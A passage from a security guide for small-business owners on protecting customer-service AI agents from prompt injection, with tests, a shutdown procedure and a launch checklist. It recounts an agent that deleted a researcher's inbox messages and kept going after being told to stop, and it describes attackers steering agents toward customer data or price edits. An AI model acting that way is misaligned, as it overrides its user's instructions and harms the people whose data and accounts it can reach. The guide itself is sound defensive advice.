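If one of these messages works, the owner has found a real problem. But Willison warns that withstanding a fixed set of test messages proves little, because real attackers adapt theirs.

A better test is for the owner to bypass the model, sign in with the agent's own account, and try to open the full customer list or edit a price. If the account can do either, she should assume a stranger may one day get the agent to do it too. She should also run the fixed workflows with another customer's details. Both tests are worth repeating whenever somebody adds a connector or changes a permission.

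### Switching the agent off

The owner can't rely on telling an agent to stop. Yan recounts how a safety researcher instructed an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. The owner needs controls outside the chat, and a written list of every service the agent connects to. If she suspects an attack, she can work through these steps:

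1. Turn off the trigger and unpublish the agent, so that no new message starts it.
2. Revoke its access in each connected service. Deleting the agent from the platform may not be enough, because a thief could still have a working copy of the token.
3. Cancel its model keys, change the password of its account and sign that account out everywhere.
4. Save the logs, the agent's settings and any suspicious messages before deleting anything.
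5. Look for changes that would let an attacker return, such as a new user, a scheduled task or a rule that forwards email.
6. Work out whose data the agent could have exposed, and get advice on whether the law requires the company to tell them.
7. Find the cause before reconnecting the agent, and give it new tokens and keys.

If a stranger has taken over a self-hosted server, someone should disconnect it from the internet before the owner creates new keys. Otherwise the attacker may be able to copy them immediately.

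She should practise the first three steps before launch and write down how long they take. A colleague should know how to do them too, since an attack may come while she is away.

### A one-page checklist

The steps within each group run roughly from the most protection for the least effort to the least.

**Before building**

1. Write down the agent's one job, and remove every connector that the job doesn't need.
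2. List everyone whose text can reach the agent, including through forms and old records.
3. Apply the Rule of Two. If the agent has all three properties, remove one or add a reliable check.
4. Choose a hosted platform unless a named person will install updates within a day.

**While building**

5. Give the agent its own account with as few permissions as possible.
6. Take the customer's identity from a login, or send details only to the address already on the record.
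7. Use fixed workflows for lookups and edits, with no input for prices or recipients.
8. Keep card numbers, passwords and keys out of the agent's instructions and records.
9. Require approval for refunds and other rare actions that are hard to undo.

**Before launch**

10. Set a spending limit on each model key.
11. Sign in as the agent and try to open or change what it shouldn't.
12. Send it hostile messages through every public route.
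13. Practise switching it off.

**Every month**

14. Remove unused agents, forms, connectors and add-ons.
15. Read a sample of the agent's log, including some of its longest incoming messages.

### When to bring in a specialist

Some projects need more than a careful builder with a checklist. The owner should get help before launch if:

- the agent has all three properties and nobody can supply a reliable check
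- it handles health records, payroll or full card numbers
- it can move money without a person's approval
- the website's login has to identify customers to the agent
- it depends on custom code, or on several agents that pass work to each other
- the company runs the platform on its own server and part of it must be public
- nobody can name the accounts it uses or explain how to revoke their access

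A few hours of a specialist's time may be enough for a small agent if the owner brings a list of its connectors, accounts and permitted actions. If the help costs more than the agent would save, she can build the version that answers only from the returns policy and keep handling questions about individual orders herself.
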